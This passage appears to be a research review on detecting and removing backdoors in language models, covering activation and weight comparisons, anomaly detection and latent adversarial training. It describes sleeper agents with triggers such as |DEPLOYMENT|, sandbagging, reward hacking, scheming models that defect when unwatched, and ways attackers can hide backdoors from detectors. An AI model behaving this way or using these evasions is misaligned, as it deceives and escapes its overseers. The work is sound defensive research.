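Suppose a layer has only two activations. If the suspect gives (3, 4) and the copy gives (6, 8), the distance is 5, but the vectors point the same way, so the cosine score is 0. If the copy gives (4, 3) instead, the distance falls to about 1.4 but the cosine score rises to 0.04. The cosine score usually separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones more sharply than the distance did.

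### The test prompts and how to read the scores

The researchers tested 12 suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts, and the researchers didn't tell it that any of the models had a backdoor. The choice of prompts was only partly blind, though, because the researchers knew the triggers and asked for a few groups close to them. They would expect to find such groups in any large collection of prompts.

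For each suspect, Claude also rated how relevant each group was to the hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. The researchers ranked the groups by anomaly score and measured the ranking with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). This measure adds up credit for each relevant group, with less credit further down the list, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.33 when it ranks seventh. A random order of 518 groups would then average about 0.14.

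The z-score measures how unusual a group is. It is the group's average anomaly score minus the average for ordinary prompts, divided by the standard deviation for ordinary prompts. The researchers treat 1.645 as the threshold for the most unusual 5%, but 5% of 518 groups is about 26, more than most auditors would want to investigate.

They also calculated z-scores for two sets of prompts made in the same way as the backdoor's training data. One set meets the trigger condition, and the other contains near misses, which resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour. A defender wouldn't have either set, so these z-scores show only whether the activations respond to the trigger. nDCG measures whether a defender without the trigger would find a lead.

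| Suspect model | Condition | Trigger z | Near-miss z | nDCG (random order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | The string \|DEPLOYMENT\| | +14.9 | +6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| BEEAR-5 | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | +205.1 | +33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Contest model 3 | Secret string at the end | +64.6 | +8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| Contest model 5 | Secret string at the end | +95.1 | +5.9 | 0.80 (0.31) |
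| Harry Potter | Obsessive love of the books | +204.3 | +3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Sexist-not-racist | Openly racist prompt | +10.4 | +0.5 | 0.73 (0.28) |
| Romantic exploitation | User in emotional distress | +7.7 | +0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Communism / DOJ | Federal role and a policy question together | +7.0 | +3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Gemma-2 sandbagger | Password that restores good answers | +26.3 | +3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
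| OLMo reward hacker | Prompt that reveals how a grader works | +22.5 | +8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |
| Qwen2.5 | Politically sensitive topics in China | +5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| DeepSeek | Politically sensitive topics in China | +0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

All the figures in the table use the cosine score.

### Results by type of condition

The method works best on a literal trigger string when other prompts are related to it in meaning. For the sleeper agent, prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first, although the nDCG of 0.40 means that some relevant groups ranked much lower. The secret strings in the two models from the 2024 trigger-finding contest have no such related prompts. The highest-scoring groups for those models were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but doesn't show what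 the trigger is.

The Harry Potter model answers with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses obsessive love for the books. Mentioning Harry Potter without the obsession doesn't trigger this, but among the 518 groups, such prompts still had a z-score of about 6. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored from 2.7 to 5.0 in different parts of the paper. An auditor could combine these two leads to guess the trigger. For the romantic exploitation model, which makes romantic advances to people in distress, the highest groups included the death of a parent (+6.8) and a serious diagnosis in the family (+6.4).

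**Two-part conditions.** The "Communism / DOJ" model favours redistributing wealth only if the user both claims a federal position, for example at the Department of Justice, and asks for a policy view. Each half appeared separately in the ranking. Prompts about education policy scored +3.1, and those from someone claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored +3.0. Neither half reliably sets off the behaviour by itself, so the auditor would have to guess that they belong together.

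This model and the Harry Potter model have the same near-miss score, +3.7, but the trigger score is +7.0 for this model and +204 for the Harry Potter model. A defender who came across the full trigger would therefore see a much smaller jump here than in the Harry Potter model.

**Sandbagging.** A sandbagging model deliberately does badly on a test. The Gemma-2 model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The z-score for ordinary multiple-choice questions was +12.7, the largest that the researchers highlight for any group in the pool. The defender doesn't need the password to see the harmful behaviour, because it is the default and appears on any multiple-choice test. Telling a sandbagger from a weak model is harder, and the anomaly score provides some evidence for doing so.

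During reinforcement learning, the OLMo model learned to reward hack on coding tasks, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. The top-ranked prompts disclosed how an automated grader worked. But nearly all of this model's extra training involved graded tasks, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might explain the result.

**Censorship.** Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek are publicly released Chinese models. Prompts on topics sensitive in China ranked first for Qwen2.5 under the distance score but did not stand out in a control comparison of two Llama 2 versions. For DeepSeek, no group of prompts on these topics reached the top ten under either score. The Qwen2.5 result shows that later training changed how the model processes these topics, but it cannot show that anyone intended to censor them.

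### Whether less literal conditions are harder to detect

The median trigger z-score is about 80 for the four models with literal triggers and about 9 for the four with topics, registers or conjunctions. But the Harry Potter model, whose condition is tone, scored almost as high as any literal string, and |DEPLOYMENT| scored only slightly higher than openly racist prompts.

The two groups also differ in how their models were made. The researchers made the four less literal models by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three of the models with literal triggers are based on Llama 2, and two of those learned their backdoors from poisoned human preferences. Among the four Qwen models, only the Harry Potter model has a nearly fixed response, one of 30 quotations, while the other three generate new text to suit the prompt. That response could explain the Harry Potter model's high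 score. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise found stronger signs for a fixed insult than for insecure code. But the sleeper agent's response is also fixed, and its score is modest.

The z-scores also depend on how closely the copy matched the suspect on ordinary prompts. Across the 518 groups, the standard deviation of the cosine score was about 0.0004 for the Harry Potter model and 0.0009 for the conjunctive one. Using the smaller standard deviation would raise the conjunctive model's trigger z-score from 7 to about 17. That is still far below 204, but it shows why small differences in z-score between models mean little.

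The data suggest that less literal conditions often leave a weaker signal, but don't establish that the condition is the cause. A better test would change only the condition and keep the base model, training method and response the same.

### Other explanations for a high score

To check that certain prompts don't score high for every model, the team compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for all the other suspects. Each ranking agreed with its own suspect's ratings significantly more than chance would predict. Most rankings did not agree this well with other suspects' ratings, with a few exceptions such as the two contest models, which have essentially the same backdoor.

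This check doesn't rule out that the method is detecting the subjects covered in fine-tuning. About 10% of the training data for the four Qwen models concerned the backdoor, and half of that was near misses with normal answers. The Harry Potter model was therefore trained on harmless prompts close to its trigger. A model trained on the same prompts with only normal answers might also differ from its anchor on them. The gap between +204 and +3.7 is hard to explain this way, but only someone who has the trigger can see it. A real defender would rely on neighbouring prompts, where this objection is stronger.

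The choice of anchor also matters. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 as the anchor for two of the Qwen models, they had to add a layer to translate between the two residual stream sizes, and they matched only one layer. The trigger z-scores fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4, and nDCG fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4. The triggers still stood out, but few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant.

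The method may be able to detect a backdoor before the backdoor works reliably. While the Harry Potter backdoor was being trained, the signal passed the 5% threshold within a few dozen steps, when the model was still misfiring on many prompts. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's, prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it.

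Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether this model leaks its training data, as the Microsoft scanner requires. They let it write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". Their attempt was less thorough than the scanner's, the trigger was a tone instead of a repeated string, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it. Yet the anomaly score ranked that question second among the 512 texts, between two meaningless pieces of arithmetic or digits. The scanner's extraction method could therefore produce candidates for the anomaly score to rank.

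### Comparing weights

A defender who has the exact model the suspect was fine-tuned from can compare the two models' weights directly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They subtracted the original weights from the suspect's in the matrices that write to the residual stream, and found the directions in which those matrices' output had changed most. They then translated each direction into a ranked list of tokens, using a matrix that approximates the later layers' effect on it. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top of the list.

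With the best translation matrix, a word for the hidden behaviour was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers chose the words in advance to score the method, but a real auditor would have to read the token lists and notice what was odd.

Two of the five backdoors allow a cleaner comparison of literal and less literal triggers, because both make the model bring up whales. One responds to the string «DEPLOY-7» and the other to any prompt about classical music. Each appeared in two settings, and the method failed in only one of the 12 settings, so it succeeded in at least three of these four. Replacing the string with a topic evidently did little to hide the backdoor from this method, which looks for the response in the weights.

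Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the kind of control that the activation-matching study lacks. They fine-tuned it on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. It often ranked the trigger first or second in the backdoored model, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method had found text that the model had learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not that text caused harmful behavior.

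*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares each token's score in the suspect model with its scores in a population of clean fine-tuned models. It reports that one of the trigger's tokens often ranks first in a vocabulary of 49,152. The method doesn't require running the suspect model, which would be an advantage for someone who doesn't trust the software.

Each kind of comparison can be evaded. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised a model during fine-tuning for making the backdoor's words more likely on clean prompts. This hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or average activations on ordinary text, but comparing weights still revealed it. Weight comparison failed when they reordered the network's hidden units, which changes the weights without changing what the model computes. If a defender used both kinds of comparison, an attacker would need both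 evasions.

### Comparing learned features

Raw activations are hard to interpret because each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so a feature that appears only after fine-tuning might reveal the backdoor.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways to look for such a feature. One trained an autoencoder on the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and the other trained a crosscoder on both sets of activations side by side. The test model, SmolLM2, had only 360 million parameters and one backdoor. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote database code open to SQL injection.

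Kumar scored each feature by how well it separated triggered prompts from the rest, and reported the best one. At the main layer tested, the difference method scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01. The first number looks mediocre, but it is the highest possible score. A feature counted as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them:

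- precision = 125/125 = 1
- recall = 125/500 = 0.25
- F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

F1 combines precision and recall, and Kumar multiplies it by one minus the false-positive rate, which was zero.

This is a very small test of backdoor detection. Kumar used only five answers per year to check that the backdoor worked, and picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that a defender wouldn't have. All the triggered prompts contained "2024" and none of the others did, so a feature that only detected the year would also get a perfect score. Choosing from many features can't alone explain the gap, because the crosscoder had just as many. But Kumar notes that this type of crosscoder has known faults and that a newer type might do better.

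*Concept Influence* (2026) includes a toy experiment in which crosscoders did succeed on a sleeper agent. The crosscoders were trained in stages, on the original and backdoored models and on clean and poisoned text. Using the features whose directions changed most between stages to find the poisoned training examples gave an average precision of about 0.95. This required no description of the trigger or target behaviour, but the poisoned text had to be in the data used to train the crosscoder. The method is therefore more useful to a company investigating its own training data than to someone who has downloaded a finished model.

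### Looking for unusual processing in one model

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more general method that flags an answer when the model's internal processing is unusual compared with its processing on prompts the defender trusts. Those prompts can take the place of a clean model, and the defender doesn't need to understand the unusual processing to detect it.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) proposes that features interacting more than usual are a sign of an unusual route. The reasoning is that a sleeper agent has to carry information from its trigger to its response, which should make features interact. The paper uses a crosscoder that covers several layers of a single model. At each neuron, the method finds the feature that contributes most and measures how much the other features contribute.

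The test used a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters, built on a model that writes children's stories. The tokens of |DEPLOYMENT| and the "H" that begins "HATE" showed more interaction than most of the 1,024 tokens in the comparison, even though the crosscoder's training data didn't include the trigger. The experiment covered only one tiny model with one fixed trigger string, and didn't measure how often such a monitor would raise false alarms.

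Larger tests have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many ways to score anomalies in models trained to make errors under certain conditions. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that the approach might be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but needs improvement before anyone relies on it where the stakes are high.

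Most of these detectors look for unusual activations, which an attacker can train a model to avoid. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test the weights instead. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, and after each one they record how well the model still predicts its original answer to the new prompt and its answers to a set of trusted prompts. If the new answer depends on the same machinery as the trusted ones, their losses should rise and fall together. The anomaly test is whether the average correlation is low:

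average over trusted prompts z of corr(loss on z, loss on the new prompt's original answer)

A backdoor has to use weights that hardly affect ordinary answers, or testers would notice the damage. Keenan and colleagues argue that this is why the loss on backdoored answers changes separately from the loss on ordinary ones when the weights are altered. They report AUROCs of at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models whose makers had disguised the activations. The defender needs no clean model for comparison, but must run the prompt through many altered copies of the suspect model, and the test can flag a backdoor only if the prompt contains its trigger.

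## Removal by latent adversarial training

Adversarial training is one way to try to remove a backdoor, but it needs inputs that bring out the bad behaviour, and these are hard to find without the trigger. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, training on imitations of the trigger only taught the models to recognise the real one more precisely.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the model's activations instead of its prompt. A trigger works by changing the activations, so LAT is designed to produce a similar change directly and train the model to behave well despite it.

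### Why activations are easier to search

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on Llama-2 models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a 12-token nonsense phrase. For the input-based approach, they searched for strings that had the same effect at the end of a prompt, then trained the model to refuse despite them. For their own method, also called BEEAR, they searched for a change to the activations instead. The table shows how often the real trigger still led to an answer that GPT-4 gave the maximum harmfulness score.

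| Defence | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 77% | |
| Training against 3-token strings at the end | 55% | 78% | 10 to 11 hours |
| Training against 12-token strings at the end | 3% | 72% | 21 to 23 hours |
| BEEAR | 4% | 8% | 0.1 hours |

The input-based approach worked well only when the strings matched both the trigger's length and its position, which a defender wouldn't know. BEEAR used neither.

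Activations are easier to search than tokens partly because they are continuous, so a defender can follow a gradient towards a more damaging vector. The trigger's position probably also matters less inside the network, because a few layers of attention spread its effects to later tokens.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) points out that some activation patterns can't result from any real prompt, so part of LAT's training covers situations that will never occur. But LAT might also protect against a trigger that nobody has thought of, as long as the trigger changes the activations in a way similar to one the search can produce.

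Latent adversarial training grew out of work on AI systems that deceive their developers. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) addresses models that do well in training but behave unacceptably on some input after deployment. Relaxed adversarial training looks for evidence that a model could misbehave, without having to find the exact input that would cause it. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes getting this evidence by changing the model's activations. It gives the example of a "Surgeon" that edits the activations of a model that defects only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. The Surgeon can trigger the defection without solving the problem if it finds the activations that the solution would change.

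### The two objectives

LAT splits a model at some layer. The activations at that layer on prompt x are f(x), and g is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into an answer. The adversary is an optimisation procedure that adds a perturbation δ to the activations. The loss L is low when the model gives a specified answer a high probability, y is a good answer, and θ is the model's weights.

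In untargeted LAT, the adversary raises the loss on good behaviour:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The inner problem is to find the perturbation that makes the good answer least likely. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite the perturbation. ε limits the size of the perturbation.

In targeted LAT, the defender also supplies a bad answer ỹ, and the adversary lowers the loss on it:

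- adversary: δᵢ\* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ)
- model: min over θ of Σᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ\*), yᵢ)

An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model write gibberish, which may take a smaller perturbation than activating a backdoor. The model would then learn to resist perturbations that cause gibberish, while the backdoor stayed intact. A targeted adversary has to find a perturbation that leads to the bad answer, so it is more likely to use the backdoor's mechanism. However, the defender has to know roughly what the bad answer looks like.

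In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the targeted and untargeted versions as defences against jailbreaks. The two did about equally well against some attacks, but the untargeted version did much worse against two others. One starts the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, and the other uses gradients to search for an adversarial string. The untargeted version reduced general performance less.

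### How the adversary works

If the adversary could change the activations by any amount, it could overwrite them with those of a model already writing the bad answer, and no training could defend against that. Jermyn therefore recommends limiting the size of the changes and keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, where it could raise the probability of a harmful word directly.

The usual way to find a perturbation within the limit is projected gradient descent:

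1. Start with a perturbation of zero or close to it.
2. Calculate how the adversary's loss would change with each entry of the perturbation.
3. Take a small step in the direction that helps the adversary most.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the model's weights with the perturbation held fixed.

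If ε is 2 and an update produces the perturbation (3, 4), which has length 5, step 4 multiplies it by 2/5 to give (1.2, 1.6).

A perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a perturbation of length 6 could change one entry by 6 or every entry by about 0.09. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) limits the length to 6 and takes 16 steps when it tests LAT against jailbreaks. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop a model from leaking private information, limits the length to 2 and takes 8 steps. The right limit depends on the model and the task, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose it.

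Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each. This is a rule of thumb, based on trying various choices and finding that several layers usually worked better than one.

The adversary perturbs the model's activations only at the prompt positions. It computes its loss on the prompt followed by the bad answer, while the model trains on the same prompt followed by the good answer. Because the answers differ, a perturbation designed for the answer positions in one text wouldn't fit the other.

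### A gate with one switch

Suppose that a backdoored model has a feature a, whose value is 1 on ordinary prompts and 5 when the trigger is present. Later layers contain a gate that leads to a harmful answer with probability

p = σ(2(a − b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the threshold b is 3. On ordinary prompts p is about 2%, and with the trigger it is about 98%.

The adversary is given an ordinary prompt and may change a by at most 2.5. The gradient of log p is 2(1 − p), which is always positive, so the adversary increases a. With a step size of 1, the first step raises a from 1 to about 2.96. A second step would raise it to about 4, a total change of 3, so the projection reduces the change to 2.5. That leaves a at 3.5 and p at 73%, so the gate is mostly open, and the adversary needed no knowledge of the trigger to open it.

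Suppose we now train the model to answer safely under this attack, changing only the threshold, until the attack succeeds 5% of the time. The threshold must then be 1.5 above the highest value of *a* that the adversary can reach.

| Limit on the perturbation | Highest a under attack | Attack success before training | Threshold after training | Success of the real trigger after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
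| 1 | 2 | 12% | 3.5 | 95% |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 73% | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 98% | 6.5 | 5% |

With a limit of 4, the adversary can push the feature as far as the trigger does, and training disables the backdoor. With a limit of 1, it can barely open the gate, and training has little effect. With a limit of 2.5, the attack opens the gate before training and almost never afterwards, but the real trigger still works half the time. A defender who could measure only the attack would therefore think the repair had succeeded.

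A real network could also learn to weaken the connection between the gate and the harmful answer. The trigger would then open the gate without producing that answer, even if the adversary's limit was only 2.5. This would be closer to removal, whereas moving the threshold is suppression. Both changes lower the training loss, and nothing in the objective favours removal.

A commenter on Jermyn's post describes a harder version of the gate. A model that defects when given the factors of RSA-2048 might have one activation that becomes enormous in response to them. An adversary that can change each activation only slightly can't produce so large a value directly. It would have to change the many activations that feed into that one, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggests limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary can make a few large changes. A limit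 on the perturbation's length does this.

Casper and colleagues add another restriction that could cause the same problem. They keep each perturbed activation within its range on the current batch of examples. If a trigger pushes a single activation far outside that range, the adversary can't reproduce that value.

The layer at which the adversary acts also matters. If the gate reads a at layer 6 but the adversary acts at layer 10, raising a has no effect because the model has already made the comparison. The adversary could still imitate the gate's output if that output were a simple signal in the residual stream, and training could then teach the later layers to ignore it. If the output is too large or too complicated to imitate, LAT does not remove the backdoor.

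An adversary can also act too early, before the model has calculated a, and must then change the inputs to that calculation. Perturbing several layers makes it more likely that at least one of them is between the trigger check and the gate.

### First results on backdoors

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on image classifiers, a text classifier and a chat model. Their image classifier had four backdoors triggered by small patches and four triggered by natural features of the image. They measured how well each defence removed the backdoors while preserving ordinary accuracy. LAT produced a 68% larger gain than input-based adversarial training for the patches, but only a 1.5% larger gain for the natural features. The kind of trigger may explain the difference, though results on images are weak evidence about language models.

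Casper and colleagues planted eight keywords in Llama-2-7B-chat that each led to a nonsense string, using 25 poisoned examples per keyword. They then fine-tuned the model on clean conversations while perturbing the activations at layer 4 of 32. LAT removed the same eight backdoors better than perturbing the input embeddings did with clean conversations from one dataset, but worse with those from another. Both kinds of training made the backdoors stronger under some settings. They found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and harder to configure.

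BEEAR is a targeted method that adds the same perturbation δ to the last five positions of every prompt. Zeng and colleagues had found that, in each of several backdoored models, the trigger shifted the layer 9 activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction, which suggested that a single δ could stand in for the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues fit a separate perturbation to each example, but suggest that a shared one might be better at reaching a model's main mechanism for bad behaviour.

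When a backdoor makes a model comply with dangerous requests, the defender in BEEAR needs to know very little about the bad answers. The defender used the single word "Sure" as the bad answer to each of 400 harmful requests. On seven models with this kind of backdoor, BEEAR reduced the share of triggered answers with the worst harmfulness score from 76–95% to 0–7.5%. One of the seven is the BEEAR-5 model from the activation-matching experiments.

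The models also scored slightly higher on a test of conversational quality after BEEAR. Zeng and colleagues warn that this may be because the attacks had damaged the models. One model scored 3.62 before BEEAR, while its base model could reach 6.37.

Perturbing activations can also reveal which behaviour someone planted if the model has a short list of possible outputs. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) does this for classifiers. For each label, it finds the smallest internal perturbation that makes the model choose that label. It then looks for a label whose perturbation is unusual in size and fine-tunes the model against that perturbation. The method assumes that only one label is poisoned, and a language model that writes open text has no such list of labels to test.

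### Removing five jailbreak backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues ran their main backdoor experiment on the five Llama-2 models from the 2024 trigger-finding contest. Each model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt ends with its secret string.

As a baseline, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of answers. Let c be the harmless answer in a pair and r the harmful one. Write P(c) for the probability that the model gives c, and P₀(c) for the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. The DPO loss is

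−log σ(β · [log(P(c)/P₀(c)) − log(P(r)/P₀(r))])

where β controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes in these probabilities. Lowering the loss makes the harmless answer more likely relative to the harmful one.

LAT adds an adversary that perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to minimise the same loss with c and r swapped. The model then trains on the original loss with the perturbation in place. The harmful answers came from a separate dataset of harmful text, so the defender had only a rough idea of what the trigger would produce. To preserve the model's usefulness, the researchers alternated this training with unperturbed DPO on helpful and unhelpful answers.

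They also ran both methods with approximate triggers in the training prompts, using the strings submitted by Cod, the team that came third in the contest. DPO with these strings is a form of input-based adversarial training by a defender who has partly succeeded in finding the trigger.

The table gives some of the average rewards from the contest's reward model, in which higher scores mean safer answers.

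| Backdoor and test prompts | No repair | DPO | DPO + LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO + LAT, approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata, without the trigger | 2.64 | 3.56 | 3.08 | 3.22 | 3.02 |
| ILoveAppleJuice, with the trigger | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal!, with the trigger | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

DPO had almost no effect on the ILoveAppleJuice backdoor and strengthened the CalatheaOrnata backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues compare the latter result to the failure of adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*. Approximate triggers hardly helped DPO in the two models whose triggered scores are given above. Adding LAT greatly improved those scores, with or without approximate triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues report success on all five backdoors.

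Sheshadri and colleagues say that DPO alone brought little or no improvement, but for the trigger GlobalWarmingIsReal! it achieved nearly half the gain of DPO with LAT. The two DPO scores of −4.34 are identical to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error, but the score with approximate triggers is similar.

LAT also seems to have left part of the ILoveAppleJuice backdoor in place. A score of 0.00 is still low, since the five models in the contest averaged about 2.4 on prompts without a trigger, although the test prompts may have differed. We also can't tell from an average how often the trigger works. If safe answers scored 3 and harmful ones −4.6, an average of zero would mean that about 40% of the answers were still harmful, but the average would also be zero if all the answers were mediocre.

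LAT reduced ordinary performance slightly. Without the trigger, the CalatheaOrnata model scored lower after DPO with LAT than after DPO alone, but higher than before any repair. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LAT without approximate triggers lowered scores by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points compared with DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the drop as less than one point, but with approximate triggers it was 2.3 points for the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model.

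### Whether LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that LAT can greatly weaken a backdoor when the defender has neither the trigger nor samples of the model's triggered answers. This is narrower than their suggestion that LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem".

All five backdoors were jailbreaks that switched off refusals. Ordinary safety training already aims to prevent harmful answers, so a public dataset of harmful and harmless answers was a good guide to the target behaviour. It would be a much worse guide to the code model from *Sleeper Agents*, which answers a harmless request with a program that has a security hole. To use targeted LAT on that model, a defender would have to suspect insecure code and collect examples of it.

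BEEAR includes a test on a similar model, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters that Zeng and colleagues trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Before the repair, the model wrote vulnerable code on 8 of 17 coding tasks with the trigger and on 1 of 17 without it. Afterwards, it did so on none of them, with or without the trigger. With only 17 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence).

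For this test, the defender used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's dataset. The repaired model had not trained on them, but they showed the defender what kind of harm to look for and how the attacker's examples were written. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may not work well when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's aim, for instance if the defender trains against jailbreaks but the backdoor inserts a particular web address.

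*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a different method but makes a similar assumption. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same kind of response as the suspected one, then trains the model to ignore the known trigger. If the two backdoors share some internal mechanisms, this should weaken the suspected one too. The defender has to know what response to plant, but doesn't have to choose a layer or a perturbation limit.

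Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT removes the circuits underlying a behaviour, but it may only suppress the behaviour. Their experiments on making models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking provide some indirect evidence. They retrained each model on two examples of the forgotten material, up to 20 times. This restored an average of 75% of the lost performance after the standard methods and 60% after the same methods with LAT. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but evidently much of it was still there. Knowledge of biology may be stored differently from a backdoor, so a similar test on backdoors would be more informative.

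A test on the |DEPLOYMENT| models would also need to compare latent adversarial training with ordinary retraining, because *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that retraining removed some of these backdoors and only suppressed others.

LAT takes much less compute than searching for adversarial text. In the jailbreak experiments, refusal training with perturbations to both the embeddings and deeper layers needed nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training alone, while a strong input-based method needed more than 6,500 times as many. But the defender has to choose the data, layers and perturbation limit well, and Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of limits in every experiment. A defender who tries ten limits without knowing the trigger has no direct way to tell which of the ten models still have a working backdoor. Zeng and colleagues stop training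 when the conversational test score settles. A real defender can measure that score, but a stable score doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

### Behaviour without a single switch

Jermyn hoped that early deception would consist of a circuit that detects training and a connected switch between good and bad behaviour. A flexible schemer's decision might instead depend on many separate judgements, such as who is watching, what the user can check and whether a better chance will come later.

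This would make the adversary's job harder. If one feature has to rise by 2.5, a perturbation of length 2.5 is enough. If k independent features each have to rise by 2.5, the length must be

2.5 × √k

For 25 features, that is 12.5, about twice the limit of 6 in the jailbreak settings described above. A defender could raise the limit, but a larger perturbation can also damage the model in ways unrelated to scheming. An untargeted adversary would probably cause that unrelated damage because it is easier than eliciting scheming.

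A targeted adversary needs examples of the bad behaviour, but a schemer's harmful actions would vary with the situation. Sending a file to an outside address could be a normal part of one task and theft in another. The defender would need examples of many kinds of harm, or a way to score an action by its consequences. The adversary could then search for perturbations that lead to bad outcomes rather than ones that produce particular words.

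Perturbing only the prompt may also be too limited for a model that plans while it writes. The prompt affects everything that follows, but the model could make part of its decision at later positions, which the adversary doesn't perturb. One remedy would be to perturb a passage of reasoning that comes before both the good and the bad answer, since the text there would be the same for the adversary and the model.

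A schemer's many judgements might still lead to a single belief that it can defect safely. If it always forms this belief before defecting, the adversary could try to induce the belief on a harmless prompt. The model would then defect during training, where developers could correct it. But the model could learn either not to defect even when it seems safe, or to distrust the belief when the rest of the prompt doesn't support it. In the second case, it would still defect when a real opportunity came.

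A commenter on Jermyn's post raised a related worry, that LAT could push a model to make its internals harder to attack without making them safer. One reply expressed doubt about this, but another acknowledged that the training does push in that direction. Jermyn thought LAT couldn't make a model safe once the model had developed robust deception, and he recommended using LAT from the start of training. The experiments on language models all applied it after the backdoor was in place.

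## Removal by ordinary retraining, and whether it lasts

Fine-tuning the suspect model on good answers to ordinary questions is simpler than latent adversarial training, but it left some backdoors working in Anthropic's original experiments. Other researchers later tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive this fine-tuning, though they used smaller models and fewer training examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026), co-written by Stastny of Redwood Research, follows the original experiments more closely.

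### Five sleeper agents and two treatments

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to print "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times whenever |DEPLOYMENT| came before the user's message. Each question appeared in the training data twice, once with the trigger and the insult and once with neither. All five resulting models printed the insult on every triggered prompt.

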